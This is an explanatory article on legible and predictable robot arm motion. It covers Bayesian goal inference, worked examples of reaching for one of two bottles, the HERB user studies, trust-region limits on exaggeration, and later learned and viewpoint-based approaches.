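# Legible and predictable robot motion: how robots shape what people infer about their intentions

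## What people infer from a moving robot

Roboticists try to make robots that work around people move legibly and predictably. Both properties depend on an observer, the person who watches the robot and draws conclusions from its motion. For example, a robot arm might reach towards two cups that stand close together on a table while a person across the table waits to see which cup it will take, because she wants the other one. For much of the reach she has little evidence of which it will be, since straight paths to the two cups start out almost the same.

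Functional motion is planned only to reach a goal without collision, and it is how most robots move. Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, gives the examples of factory arms and robot vacuum cleaners, which mostly do their jobs without anyone trying to infer their intentions. If the arm is reaching for the left cup, a functional path can loop oddly and still count as a success, as long as the hand arrives and hits nothing.

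Predictable motion matches what the observer expects when she knows the goal. For example, if she knows that the arm is reaching for the left cup, she will probably expect the hand to move more or less straight to it.

Legible motion lets an observer quickly and confidently infer the correct intent, which here is the cup the arm will take. This time she hasn't been told which one it is. If the hand starts by swinging further left than it needs to, she can almost rule out the cup on the right and begin her own reach. This swing is an exaggeration, meaning a deliberate departure from the expected path that makes one intent look more likely than the others.

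The definitions of predictable and legible motion follow *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014), which explains the difference with handwriting. People make some effort to write legibly when someone else has to read the page. In a diary they use their usual scrawl, which is predictable because a friend who opened the diary would expect it, but which may be very hard to read.

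### From goal to action, and from action to goal

Predictable and legible motion correspond to two different inferences, which the psychologists Csibra and Gergely (2007), in *'Obsessed with goals'*, call "goal-to-action" and "action-to-goal". Their example is a friend in the kitchen. If you know that she is making coffee, you can predict that she will fetch water and heat it. This is a goal-to-action inference, and predictable motion matches the resulting expectation. If you don't know what she is doing but see her loading the coffee machine, you can predict that she will end up with a cup of coffee. Legible motion makes this action-to-goal inference easy. In real life, people make both inferences at once. If you expect your friend to reach for the instant coffee and her hand goes to the tea bags, you change your mind about what she is making.

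Neither inference has a unique answer. Your friend could start making coffee by planting a coffee bush, and when she pours water from a bottle into a cup, she might be filling the cup, emptying the bottle or measuring the water. Observers settle such questions easily, so they must be making some further assumption, and Csibra and Gergely compare three candidates. People might remember what similar actions led to before. They might imagine doing the action themselves and ask what their goal would be. Or they might assume that the actor is efficient and look for a goal that the action would achieve efficiently. The first two ideas fit a robot arm poorly, because most people have little experience of how one moves and don't have a body like it. The efficiency assumption still works, at least if the observer can see the possible goals and the obstacles.

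Gergely and Csibra (2003), in *Teleological reasoning in infancy*, base their account of how one-year-olds understand actions on an assumption they call the principle of rational action. Gergely explained the principle's two parts in *What should a robot learn from an infant?*, a keynote address to a robotics conference. The first is that actions serve to bring about some future state, and the second is that the actor uses the most efficient means the situation allows.

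The best-known evidence comes from an experiment that Gergely describes in the same address. Twelve-month-old infants watched an animation of a small circle jumping over an obstacle to reach a large circle until they were used to it. Then the experimenters removed the obstacle and showed two versions. In one, the small circle made the same jump over empty space, and in the other it went straight to the large circle. The infants looked longer at the jump, a sign of surprise in such experiments, although they had seen it many times and had never seen the straight approach. A control group had first watched the same jump with the obstacle behind the small circle, where it blocked nothing. Those infants looked equally long at both versions. The first group was apparently surprised by the pointless detour, not by the jump itself.

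Gergely and Csibra think that one-year-olds apply the principle of rational action without attributing any thoughts or wishes to the circle. So an observer need not believe that a robot wants anything in order to expect it to take the short way round. Csibra and Gergely cite work in which infants applied the principle to a robot. They also point out that an observer who knows too little about what the actor can and can't do will draw the wrong conclusion. This must happen often with robots, because few people could say which way a given robot's elbow bends, and a path that is efficient for the motors may look like a detour to an observer.

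### Running a planner backwards

The expectation that an agent will move efficiently can be quantified. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) describes an observer who has a rough model of how an agent plans its way to a goal, and who runs that model in reverse to infer the goal from the movement.

A cost function assigns each path a number for how inefficient the observer would find it. In the simplest case, this is the path's length. Baker and colleagues assume that agents usually, but not always, choose efficient actions, so an inefficient path is improbable but not impossible. A prior gives the probability of each goal before any movement. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a goal given the path so far is proportional to the probability of that path given that goal, multiplied by the goal's prior probability. Roboticists use the term "goal inference"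 for this step from part of a motion to a probability for each possible goal.

To find out whether people reason like this, Baker and colleagues showed 16 participants short animations of a dot moving through a simple maze with three marked goals. They told participants that the dots were intelligent aliens, each heading for a different goal. The animation stopped partway and participants rated how likely each goal was. In one maze, the dot had to go around a wall by a route that was the shortest way to goal A and roughly the shortest way to goal B. While the dot was on that shared stretch, people gave A and B similar probabilities. Once it was past the wall, a single step towards one of them was enough for people to judge which goal it was heading for.

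In another version of the maze, a gap in the wall opened a shortcut to B, but the dot still went around the wall. People now rated B as less likely early on, well before the dot had turned towards any goal. The dot moved just as it had without the gap, but an agent heading for B would now have had a better route, so people took the detour as evidence against B. The model that best fitted these ratings had the dot moving efficiently towards a goal that occasionally changes. It fitted better than a simple rule that the goal is whatever the dot has just moved towards. People saw the maze from above, and the dot's whole path stayed on the screen as a memory aid, so the fit shows what they can do under easier conditions than those beside a robot arm, where a person has a worse view and less time.

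### Why the two properties come apart

Dragan and Srinivasa apply this model to robots, with a cost function for whole paths of a hand or an arm. In the example of the two cups, suppose the prior is even, so the observer starts out thinking either cup equally likely. To use invented numbers, she expects 60 out of 100 reaches for the left cup to begin with a nearly straight path between the cups, and 50 out of 100 reaches for the right cup to begin that way. When she sees such a beginning, her probability for the left cup rises only slightly, from 50% to 60 out of 110, or about 55%.

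Now suppose the hand starts by swinging left. She would expect this in 10 of 100 reaches for the left cup but in only 1 of 100 reaches for the right cup, because it moves the hand away from that cup. Her probability for the left cup becomes 10 out of 11, or about 91%.

Predictable motion maximizes the probability of the path given the goal. The straight beginning scores higher on this measure, 60 to 10, because it is the most efficient path. Legible motion maximizes the probability of the goal given the path, with extra weight on the early part of the motion, and here the swing scores higher, 91% to 55%. A legible path can be unlikely for its own goal, as long as it is much more likely for that goal than for the others. A robot can therefore choose a path that is somewhat inefficient for reaching the intended cup but very inefficient for reaching the other one.

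Legibility and predictability often don't conflict. With a single cup on the table, the observer expects a straight reach, and that reach has only one explanation. There is also little conflict when cups stand far apart, because the straight paths to them separate almost at once. The observer's prior beliefs can help too. If she already thinks the left cup is nine times as likely to be the goal as the right one, perhaps because the right one is dirty, the start of a straight reach leaves her about 92% sure of the left cup, and a wider swing would add little. Dragan and Srinivasa add a less obvious case, a goal in the middle of a row. Any exaggeration there would lean towards one of the neighbours, so the most legible path is the predictable one. The conflict is sharpest when the goals are close together and the observer has no prior reason to favour one, which is also when she most needs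 help.

### How roboticists treated legibility before 2013

A robot that moves as expected does not necessarily make its intentions clear, though much of the earlier work assumed that it would. Dragan and Srinivasa describe researchers who tried to make robots legible by making them predictable, for example by having them learn from human demonstrations. They note that as late as 2013, Lichtenthäler and Kirsch defined legible motion as motion that both expresses intent and matches expectation. Other researchers tried to keep the robot's movements where the observer could see them. Visibility is necessary, but a person at the table can have a perfect view of a straight reach and still not know which cup it is for.

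A different approach came from animated film, where Disney animators worked out twelve principles for drawing movement that audiences would understand and believe. Schulz, Torresen and Herstad (2018) list the principles in *Animation Techniques in Human-Robot Interaction User Studies* and remark that nobody had verified them scientifically, though millions of people had watched the films. One principle, anticipation, means announcing a major action before it happens, as when a character reaches back before throwing. Another, exaggeration, means overdoing an action so the audience can more easily tell what the character feels.

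Roboticists borrowed anticipation with mixed results. *Anticipation in Robot Motion* (Gielniak and Thomaz, 2011) describes a program that takes a gesture such as a wave or a bow, finds the pose that conveys its meaning and moves that pose earlier. People then recognized the gesture sooner. But this relies on the gesture having such a pose. In a test with still images, people recognized 12 of 13 movements best from the pose the program had picked, and the exception was a reach. A reach for the left cup and a reach for the right cup involve much the same poses and differ in where the hand is going.

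For *Expressing Thought*, Takayama, Dooley and Ju (2011) worked with a Pixar animator. They showed 273 people online clips of a robot that was about to open a door, deliver a drink, direct a visitor or ask for help with its power plug. For some viewers, the robot first showed forethought, for instance by looking over the door handle and scratching its head. This affected how people perceived the robot, but it didn't significantly improve their descriptions of what the robot was trying to do. The measure was crude, since an answer counted as correct if it contained one of two keywords. But a head-scratch mainly shows that the robot is about to do something, which a person waiting for a drink already knows.

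Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, rejected the assumption that motion with one property also has the other. They called the two properties "fundamentally different and often contradictory" and defined each mathematically, based on inferences that run in opposite directions. A planner could then optimise the goal inference directly. When Dragan and Srinivasa had a computer search for the path that made the correct goal most probable, the path bent away from the other object. This exaggeration, which animators also use, followed from Bayes' rule and a preference for short paths without being programmed in. That supports the model, but experiments with people are needed to show that observers infer the correct goal from the bend.

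### People do it too

Humans often exaggerate their movements for each other, which is another reason to take the idea seriously. Psychologists call this sensorimotor communication. A person doing something practical, such as carrying a table, adjusts the movement so that it also informs a partner. *Informing, Coordinating, and Performing* (Vesper and Sevdalis, 2020) reviews the experiments. When pianists playing duets could not hear each other properly, they lifted their fingers higher, and the visible movement helped them stay in time. In another task, only one member of each pair knew where the next target was. That person moved with a higher arc towards far targets than towards near ones, which let the partner anticipate the location.

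Pezzulo, Donnarumma and Dindo (2013), in *Human Sensorimotor Communication*, offer a theory of when people exaggerate their movements to signal what they intend to do. Exaggerating takes more effort or an awkward posture, so people do it only if it helps the joint task enough. A volleyball player, for example, might overdo the start of a pass to the right so that a teammate will know where the ball is going. In the paper's simulations, the signalling movement differs most from the ordinary one near the beginning, when the two possible actions still look alike, and returns to it towards the end. In an earlier experiment, Pezzulo and colleagues found that people stopped signalling once their partner was no longer uncertain. The volleyball player can also use exaggeration to feint and mislead an opponent.

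On this theory, the signaller is trying both to get the ball to the right place and to change what somebody believes. Similarly, a robot that plans for legibility chooses its motion to influence what a person believes, even if the path is less efficient. Experiments with such robots therefore have to test whether people reach the correct belief sooner, and whether having that belief helps them do anything.

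## Reaching for one of two bottles

A robot that plans its motion around an observer's beliefs needs a way to calculate those beliefs. In 2013, Dragan and colleagues worked one out for a simple case, a hand reaching for one of two objects that stand close together, and compared its predictions with what people inferred. Dragan sets out the calculation most fully in her thesis. Each of its few steps adds an assumption about the observer, and one of those assumptions failed when people watched a real robot.

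### From part of a path to a probability

Suppose the hand started at a point S and has got as far as a point Q. The observer wonders how likely it is that the hand is going to a particular goal G, such as the bottle on the right. By Bayes' rule,

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(path so far | G) × P(G)

P(G) is the prior, and ∝ means "is proportional to". To get probabilities, you calculate the right-hand side for every goal and divide each result by the total.

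The hard part is P(path so far | G), the probability of seeing this beginning if the hand is going to G. This probability is the fraction of all possible paths from S to G that begin with the stretch the observer has just seen, with each path weighted by how likely she finds it.

Dragan models the probability that the observer assigns to a path as proportional to exp(−C), where C is the path's cost and exp(−C) is e (about 2.72) raised to the power −C. Each extra unit of cost divides the probability by about 2.72, so long detours quickly become very improbable. Dragan justifies this form with the principle of maximum entropy. If you know only the average cost that the observer expects, many probability distributions fit, and the exponential one requires the fewest assumptions beyond that average. This gives a modeller a reason to choose it but isn't evidence that people's expectations have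 this shape.

If the cost of a path is the sum of the costs of its parts, the stretch already covered can be separated from the rest:

P(path so far | G) ∝ exp(−C(path so far)) × ∫ exp(−C(path from Q to G)) / ∫ exp(−C(path from S to G))

Each integral adds up all the possible paths between two points. A computer can do this exactly for simple robots, but for an arm with many joints it takes too long. Dragan therefore uses an approximation called Laplace's method. Since probability falls so fast as cost rises, the cheapest path and its near neighbours make up most of the total. The method treats the cost as a bowl with the cheapest path at the bottom. The integral then comes to exp(−cost of the cheapest path) times a factor for the width of the bowl, and if the cost function is quadratic, that factor is the same for every goal and drops out. With V_G(Q) for the cost of the cheapest path from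 Q to G, the result is

P(G | path so far) ∝ exp(−C(path so far) − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S)) × P(G)

The formula adds the effort the hand has already used to the least effort it would still need to reach G, then compares this total with the least effort needed to reach G from the start. If the total is much larger, G is probably not where the hand is going.

### The same calculation with numbers

This example uses made-up coordinates and takes path length as the cost. The robot's hand starts at (0, 0) and reaches for a bottle at (2, 10). Another bottle stands at (−2, 10). Both are about 10.20 units from the start, and the observer has no prior reason to favour either as the target.

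| Position of the hand | Distance covered | Distance left to the true goal | Distance left to the other goal | Probability of the true goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 3), on the straight path | 3.06 | 7.14 | 7.47 | 0.58 |
| (2, 3), after a swing to the right | 3.61 | 7.00 | 8.06 | 0.74 |

On the straight path, the hand is 0.33 units closer to the true goal than to the other one. Since exp(0.33) is about 1.39, the true goal is 1.39 times as likely as the other, which gives it a probability of 0.58. After the swing, the difference is 1.06 units, the true goal is 2.89 times as likely, and its probability is 0.74. If the hand now goes straight to the true goal, the whole path is 10.61 units long, only 4% longer than the direct one.

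The distance already covered doesn't affect this result. It contributes the same factor, exp(−3.61), for both bottles, so it cancels when you divide by the total. *A new approach to evaluating legibility* (Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano, 2022) leaves it out of the formula altogether. If the hand looped around twice before arriving at (2, 3), the formula would still give 0.74, though a person who had watched the loops might well conclude that the robot was broken. The distance cancels only if the observer applies the same cost function to both goals. Dragan's thesis also allows a different cost function for each goal, and then the cost of the motion so far can matter.

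The cost of the lowest-cost path from the start, V_G(S), cancels here only because the bottles are equally far away. It would matter in the maze that Baker and colleagues used, where the gap in the wall lowers V_B(S) and therefore the probability of goal B.

The absolute probabilities also depend on the unit of cost. If cost were measured in units half as long, the same two positions would give 0.66 and 0.89. Choosing the unit means guessing how strictly the observer expects efficiency. The swing separates the goals better in any unit, so the order of the two positions doesn't change.

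### Scoring a path and improving it

A legible path should make the true goal probable early on, so the score for a whole path is a weighted average of that probability over time:

legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt, with f(t) = T − t

T is the duration of the motion. The weight is greatest at the start, half as large at the midpoint and zero at the end, when anyone can see which bottle the hand has reached. In the illustration, if the hand moves at constant speed, the straight path scores about 0.62 and the path through (2, 3) about 0.70. The predictability score is exp(−C). By that measure, an observer who already knew the goal would find the bent path about two-thirds as likely as the straight one.

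Roboticists still use these formulas. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) measures legibility with the same goal inference and weights, using path length as the cost function.

A computer can use the legibility score to search for a better path. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) describes a gradient method that starts from the most predictable path, stored as a row of points. For each point, the computer works out which small shift would raise the score fastest. It then moves the points a little in those directions, spreading each shift along the path so that the path bends smoothly, and repeats the process.

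Dragan and Srinivasa use the squared speed of the hand, added up over the motion, as their cost function. A straight line at constant speed minimizes this cost, and V_G has a short formula, so the search runs quickly. With two goals, the search pushes every point on the path in the same direction, away from the other goal and towards the side of the true one. The push never reaches zero, however far the path has bent, so the method needs a trust region, which is a limit on the path's cost. The same search aimed at a false goal produces deceptive motion.

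The search produces a wider bend when the goals are closer together. Changing the weights f(t) moves the bend earlier or later. Dragan and Srinivasa ran the search with a cost function that penalises coming near an obstacle, but the legible path still passed much closer to the obstacle than the predictable one did, because the two goals were easiest to tell apart on that side. The search can also get stuck on a path that is better than its neighbours but not the best available, so the result depends on the starting path.

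### The experiment with three characters

To test whether people make inferences in the way the formula assumes, Dragan and colleagues recruited 432 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They made videos of three characters, a dot on a screen, a human actor, and a two-armed mobile robot called HERB, each reaching for one of two objects that stood close together. They designed two paths by hand for each character, one with the higher predictability score and one with the higher legibility score, so the experiment tested the scores but not the search for the best path.

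The researchers tried to make sure that people judged only the path. They kept HERB's timing, elbow position and finger movements identical in both videos. They cropped out the actor's head because his gaze might have given the goal away, and they slowed the videos down so that people's reaction times would matter less.

In the test of early recognition, each person watched a single video and stopped it as soon as they knew the goal. A wrong answer scored zero, and a correct one scored more the earlier it came. Scores averaged 6.75 for the exaggerated, legible paths and 5.73 for the predictable ones, while guessing at random moments would average 2.5. The difference was statistically significant (p = .019) but small, with the type of path accounting for about 2% of the variation in scores (η² = .02).

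A small effect shouldn't be too surprising, because the formula gave HERB's legible path a legibility score of 0.67, only slightly above the 0.63 for its predictable path. These scores are on a different scale from the ones people earned, but they suggest that the experiment tested a fairly small difference in legibility. It also used only one arrangement of objects, with the same goal every time.

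Scoring wrong answers as zero is a bit harsh too, since someone who guesses wrong at four seconds will probably have changed their mind by ten. So Dragan and Srinivasa also estimated the probability of a correct answer at each moment, starting at one half and rising to certainty by the end. The probability was higher for the legible paths throughout. The advantage looked clear for the dot and HERB and weaker for the human actor. People who watched the actor were usually right but took longer to answer. Dragan and Srinivasa suspect that we have such firm expectations about human movement that even a slightly odd reach makes us hesitate, but this is a guess, since the difference between characters was not statistically significant.

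The other test measured expectation. People saw the character in its starting position, learned which object it would reach for, and drew the path they imagined. Then they watched both videos and rated from 1 to 7 how well each matched what they had expected. Overall, the predictable paths scored 0.8 points higher, again a significant but small effect (η² = .02). The result depended heavily on the character, and it was clear for the dot. Dragan and Srinivasa count the human actor's result as support too, but they report a p-value of 0.28 for that comparison, which would normally mean no reliable difference. The same figure appears in Dragan's thesis. Unless it is a misprint, only the dot's result clearly supported the theory.

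For HERB the prediction failed outright. People found the legible path at least as close to their expectations as the supposedly predictable one.

### What people expected of HERB

For the dot and the actor, people mostly drew a straight line to the object. For HERB, some drew a straight line and others drew something closer to the legible path.

To find out why, Dragan and Srinivasa asked five people with no technical background how HERB would reach for the bottle. Each described a different motion or gave a different reason for it. Two thought the hand would come in from the right, away from the other object, one because she thought HERB's hand was so big that it would otherwise knock the object over, and the other because she thought a robot would be more careful than a human. A third doubted that HERB was flexible enough to reach naturally and expected it to move one joint at a time,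 so that the hand would follow two straight segments with a corner on the right. A fourth expected a grasp from above, which seemed to suit HERB's hand better. The fifth imagined HERB using the other object as a prop to push against.

These people all expected HERB to move sensibly given what they thought its body could do, which is consistent with the principle of rational action. But they had different ideas about its body, and therefore different cost functions. The experiment had assumed that everybody had the same cost function, one that favours straight lines.

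The interviews also suggest how HERB's bent path could be both legible and expected. The person who worried about the other object expects a reach for the right-hand bottle to come in from the right, and presumably a reach for the left-hand one to come in from the left. For her, the swing to the right matches expectation and also reveals the goal early. Neither path matched the expectations of the person who anticipated a grasp from above.

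The legible path still helped people recognise HERB's goal, even though the cost function was wrong for many of them. Revealing a goal probably takes a less accurate model than predicting the exact path an observer expects, which depends on what they think about elbows, hand size and caution. The robot only has to make a movement that would be a worse way of reaching the other bottle, and people with quite different ideas about HERB can agree that swinging right is a poor way to reach the bottle on the left.

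### Finding the observer's cost function

One remedy is to learn the cost function from the observer. She demonstrates how she expects the robot to move, and a program infers a cost function that would make her examples efficient. Dragan reports that this works for robots with few ways of moving, such as a wheeled robot on a floor, but becomes intractable for arms with many joints. Novices also find it hard to give good demonstrations for a robot arm.

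A robot could also copy how people reach. *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a single cost function, with weights that change during the reach, that predicts how different people reach from different postures. The researchers have not yet tested it on full three-dimensional arm motion. The function might suit a robot that people expect to move like a human, but the people Dragan and Srinivasa interviewed expected HERB to reach differently because it wasn't human.

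More recent work often avoids hand-written cost functions. *SLOT-V* (2022) argues that hand-built models of human expectations may be too simple for complicated scenes, and proposes learning the observer model from data. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) describes the field's later move to learned methods, including diffusion models, which generate a motion by gradually refining random noise. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) gives a similar account and presents learning as a way to avoid tuning cost functions by hand.

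Learning from data solves the problem only if the data come from observers. *Through the Clutter* (2024) describes one system trained on examples labeled with earlier legibility measures, and another that uses an earlier measure to guide a generative model. If an earlier measure assumes that every observer expects a straight line, the new system will probably inherit that assumption.

Wallkotter and colleagues point out that researchers usually compare their own method with one alternative, on one movement between two fixed points, and then declare it better in general. Comparing ten methods in pairs would take 45 experiments. To learn which measures agree best with people, they instead made a fixed set of videos of a robot arm, none produced by the methods under test. They stopped each video partway and asked people to guess the goal. The share of correct guesses is the human benchmark for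 each motion, and researchers can judge any formula by how well its scores agree with that benchmark.

According to *Through the Clutter*, the best of the ten measures it compared was one by Bodden and colleagues, not Dragan's. Bodden's formula projects a likely endpoint from the hand's current position or velocity and penalises that endpoint's distance from the intended goal. It doesn't compare that goal with rival goals. The comparison covered only two pick-up scenes, so it doesn't refute the Bayesian account, but a formula can evidently do well without modelling the observer's whole inference.

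### Teaching people what to expect

People may be able to learn how a robot moves when the robot can't easily learn what they expect. Researchers often show participants a robot in action before an experiment, assuming this will correct their expectations. *Familiarization to Robot Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) tests that assumption.

An earlier online follow-up with 16 people had given some reason for optimism. After watching HERB reach for an object in a different place, about 70% of them chose the predictable path over the legible one as closer to what they expected. Seeing one example had apparently cleared up some misconceptions about HERB's joints.

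The learning task in the full study was about as easy as possible. HERB always reached for a bottle on a table, and 25 people watched it reach for 13 different bottle positions, from the simplest reach to the most complicated. They knew they were supposed to learn how it moved. Before and after this training, they watched three possible motions in each of six test situations and picked the one they had expected. The wrong options differed from the right one by at least 20 centimetres at the hand or elbow, so the differences were easy to see.

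Accuracy rose from 62% to 77%, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among the three motions. Even in situations that people had seen during training, it reached only 84%. Accuracy did not improve for two bottle positions at the edge of the table that Dragan and Srinivasa had held back, although the differences between types of situation were not statistically significant. People still felt that they could now predict HERB's motion in a new situation, rating their confidence at 5.76 out of 7 on average.

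Next, Dragan and Srinivasa changed the cost function so that HERB moved its wrist less and its shoulder more, the opposite of what people do when they reach. A new group of 24 started at 34%, close to chance, and reached 48% after training. When the ordinary motion was among the options, 48% still picked it, while 43% picked the motion they had just been trained on. So training shifted their expectations but didn't override their sense of how an arm should move.

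People who saw 21 examples did no better than those who saw 13, and those who saw 29 did worse. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that with so many examples, people may stop trying to remember each one and form a less accurate general rule instead, though they admit that the drop could be chance. *Learning about Robot Motions with Variation Theory* (2023) offers a different explanation, drawn from research on classroom learning. It treats the training as largely repetition and argues that people also need contrast, meaning examples of what the robot would not do. This is plausible, because seeing 29 correct reaches doesn't show people which other reaches to rule out.

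In a final experiment, Dragan and Srinivasa asked 16 people to stand as close to the real HERB as they could while feeling sure that its arm wouldn't hit them during its reach. Even before training, they stood about 33 inches (84 centimetres) away on average, although the arm could extend at least 45 inches. After watching the videos, they moved about 7 inches closer. On average they judged the safe distance for that particular reach quite well, but half of them ended up too close.

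Dragan and Srinivasa conclude that less predictable motion might sometimes be safer, because it keeps people from trusting the robot too much. The evidence is thin. The increase in the number of people standing too close just missed statistical significance, and the study had no comparison group that skipped the videos, so some people might have moved closer on a second try anyway. But the increase fits the earlier result, in which people were confident about new situations but did not improve at the positions they had never seen.

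## How much exaggeration helps before it confuses

A robot reaching for the bottle on the right can make its goal clearer by swinging its hand slightly to the right. Dragan's formula always counts a bigger swing as clearer, which is a problem because a hand that strays far enough off course will confuse people.

In the earlier example, the hand starts at (0, 0) and the bottles are at (2, 10) and (−2, 10). The true goal, on the right, had a probability of 0.58 when the hand was on the straight path and 0.74 when it had swung out to (2, 3). If the hand goes out to (8, 3) instead, it is 9.22 units from the true goal and 12.21 from the other one, so the probability of the true goal rises to about 0.95. But the whole path is then 74% longer than the direct one, and a person at the table would probably wonder what had gone wrong.

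The formula doesn't account for this because it only compares the goals with each other. The two probabilities must add up to one, so a path that is a very poor route to the right-hand bottle, but an even worse route to the left-hand one, counts as strong evidence that the robot is reaching for the right-hand bottle. Real observers can also conclude that the robot is broken or doing something else.

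### Adding "neither"

Adding a third explanation for the observer to consider, "neither bottle", shows how much this matters. The formula first gives each bottle a weight of exp(−extra length), where the extra length is how much longer the trip to that bottle has become than the direct route, and then turns the weights into probabilities. A bottle has a weight of 1 while the hand is still on the direct route to it. We assume that "neither" has a weight of 0.2 wherever the hand goes, since a robot doing something else might do anything.

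| Position of the hand | Extra length for the true goal | Probability of the true goal, two bottles only | Probability of the true goal, with "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 3), on the straight path | 0 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| (2, 3) | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| (4, 3) | 2.08 | 0.87 | 0.36 |
| (8, 3) | 7.57 | 0.95 | under 0.01 |

A mild swing still helps, and (2, 3) is close to the most helpful position at that height. By (4, 3), "neither" is the most likely explanation, and at (8, 3) it is almost certain. The distance the hand has already covered now affects the inference too, whereas it cancelled out when the observer was choosing only between the bottles. If the hand looped around twice before arriving at (2, 3), the observer would lean towards "neither".

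The weight of 0.2 is made up, and with a smaller weight, a wider swing would be best. The example only shows that clarity can peak and then drop sharply while the value of the original formula keeps rising.

### A limit on cost

Dragan and Srinivasa did not add a "neither" option. They kept the formula and restricted the search to paths on which they expected it to hold. Their trust region is the rule

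C ≤ β

where C is the cost of the whole path in the observer's eyes and β is the highest cost the designer allows. Below the limit, the search runs as before. Once the path reaches the limit, the computer removes the part of each further step that would raise the cost and corrects any small overshoot. The path can still change shape, but it can't become any more expensive. Since the cost in their example is squared speed added up over the motion, β is not a percentage of extra length, and a value that suits one table may not suit another.

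The same problem arises when a program chooses a sequence of separate actions instead of a curve. In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, Persiani and Hellström had a computer pick the most legible of up to 200 plans for tasks such as stacking blocks and delivering goods. Without a penalty for length, some of its plans included pointless loops and were three to six times as long as necessary. A small penalty per action brought the delivery plans down to 17% longer than the shortest ones, and they were still 43% more legible by the program's own measure. A penalty ten times larger removed most of that gain. The test used only simulated observers.

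### Testing the limit on people

Dragan and Srinivasa tested seven sizes of trust region by showing people a dot moving towards one of two goals. One path was predictable, with no exaggeration, and the other six used β values of 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320. They recruited 320 people online and got 297 usable responses. Each person watched one slow, 28-second video and stopped it as soon as they knew the goal. Earlier correct answers scored higher, as in the experiment with three characters.

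The size of the trust region, β, accounted for about 20% of the variation in scores, ten times as much as the type of path had in that earlier experiment. People did reliably better than with the predictable path at every size from β = 20 upwards, but not at β = 10. The average score was highest at β = 40.

Dragan and Srinivasa had predicted that scores would then fall, but they did not fall significantly, even at β = 320. This may be because of when people stopped the video. At high values of β, most people stopped it near the beginning, when the dot had clearly set off to one side, so they never saw the strange part of the path. Some of the others waited until nearly the end, when the dot was arriving at its goal. The score therefore measured very little about the middle of the motion.

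The researchers ran a follow-up with 90 people, who all had to watch the first half of a path before answering. Each person saw the predictable path, the path for β = 40 or the path for β = 320. They then guessed the goal, rated their confidence from 1 to 7, and rated how strongly they believed that the dot was going to neither goal. Confidence in a wrong answer counted against them. People scored better with the β = 40 path than with either of the others (t(57) = 2.43 for the comparison with β = 320). The p-value printed beside that figure doesn't fit it and is probably a misprint. The difference between these two paths was much larger for the belief in "neither", which was stronger among people who saw the β = 320 path (t(57) = 5.7, p < .001).

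The question may have suggested the answer "neither" to people, but everyone answered the same question, so it doesn't explain the difference between the groups. A bigger limitation is that the follow-up tested nothing between 40 and 320, so it shows that a very large exaggeration confuses people but not where the confusion starts. This may not matter much to a designer, because the first experiment found no benefit beyond 40.

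That number comes from one dot and one pair of goals, and Dragan and Srinivasa leave open how to choose β elsewhere. They suggest learning it from the user, or setting it by how ambiguous the scene is, so that the robot may exaggerate more when its predictable path reveals little about its goal. They also think a human figure would need a smaller β than a dot or a robot, because people have firmer expectations of how humans move.

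They admit that the trust region only keeps the robot away from paths where the model is badly wrong and doesn't repair the model. Adding "neither" to the formula would give the search a natural place to stop, but someone would have to choose its weight, which is about as hard as choosing β.

### Neighbours, distance and clutter

In some scenes, exaggeration can help only a little even if the limit on it is high, such as when the goal is in the middle of a row or an obstacle stands where the path would bend.

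Dragan and Srinivasa also found that their search bends the path more when the objects are close to the hand's starting point. Over a short distance, the hand could still switch to the other object with little extra movement, so a slight swing doesn't rule that object out.

On a crowded table, an object may have neighbours on every side. *Through the Clutter* (2024) reports an in-person study of this with 40 participants and two large, two-armed Baxter robots. One robot faced five objects in a row, and the other faced 20 bunched together. The robots paused partway through each reach, and participants ranked up to five guesses about the target. The researchers scored the guesses by their distance from the correct object, adjusted for the spacing between objects.

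Every participant saw two planners. The first was a version of the method by Bodden and colleagues, which keeps the hand high until it is over the target and then drops it. The second treats the target as a magnet that attracts the hand and the other objects as magnets that repel it. With five objects, the two planners did about equally well. With 20, guesses were worse for both (p < .0001), but the magnet planner did better, clearly in the first part of the reach (p < .0001) and less clearly in the second (p < .05).

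The crowded table had four times as many objects as the row of five, and they were closer together, so the study can't separate the effect of number from the effect of spacing. Some of the drop must come from having more objects to choose from. Still, a planner's performance on the row did not predict its performance well on the crowded table, and most legibility studies use scenes at least as tidy as the row.

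Many participants commented that sharp turns were confusing and asked for smoother motion or straight lines, and some disliked the way the first planner hovered. Others were confused by the pauses, which were part of the experiment's design and not produced by either planner. The participants' advice was inconsistent enough that the researchers suspect personal taste plays a part.

### What the observer can see

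Dragan's formula assumes that the observer always knows exactly where the robot's hand is. This is roughly true for a sideways swing when the observer sits across the table from the robot. An observer sitting beside the robot may hardly notice the same swing, because the hand moves towards or away from her.

Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, deal with this by projecting the path and the goals onto the flat image the observer sees, and scoring paths in that image. From the side, the bottle further from the observer appears higher than the nearer one, so when the robot reaches for the far bottle, the search bends the path upwards instead of sideways. The upward path is no less efficient for the robot than the sideways one, and it is clearer from the side but less clear to someone who can see the hand's exact position. In their user studies, people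 recognised the goal significantly better when the robot had planned for their viewpoint. However, a single bend will often not suit two people sitting in different places.

They treat hidden parts of the path similarly. If a box briefly blocks the observer's view, exaggerating behind it makes the motion less efficient and gives her no information. The program makes the hidden stretch nearly straight and uses the saving to make a wider bend where she can see it. In their model, the probability she assigns to the true goal keeps rising while the hand is out of sight, but more slowly, because she has no reason to assume that the hand is still swinging outwards.

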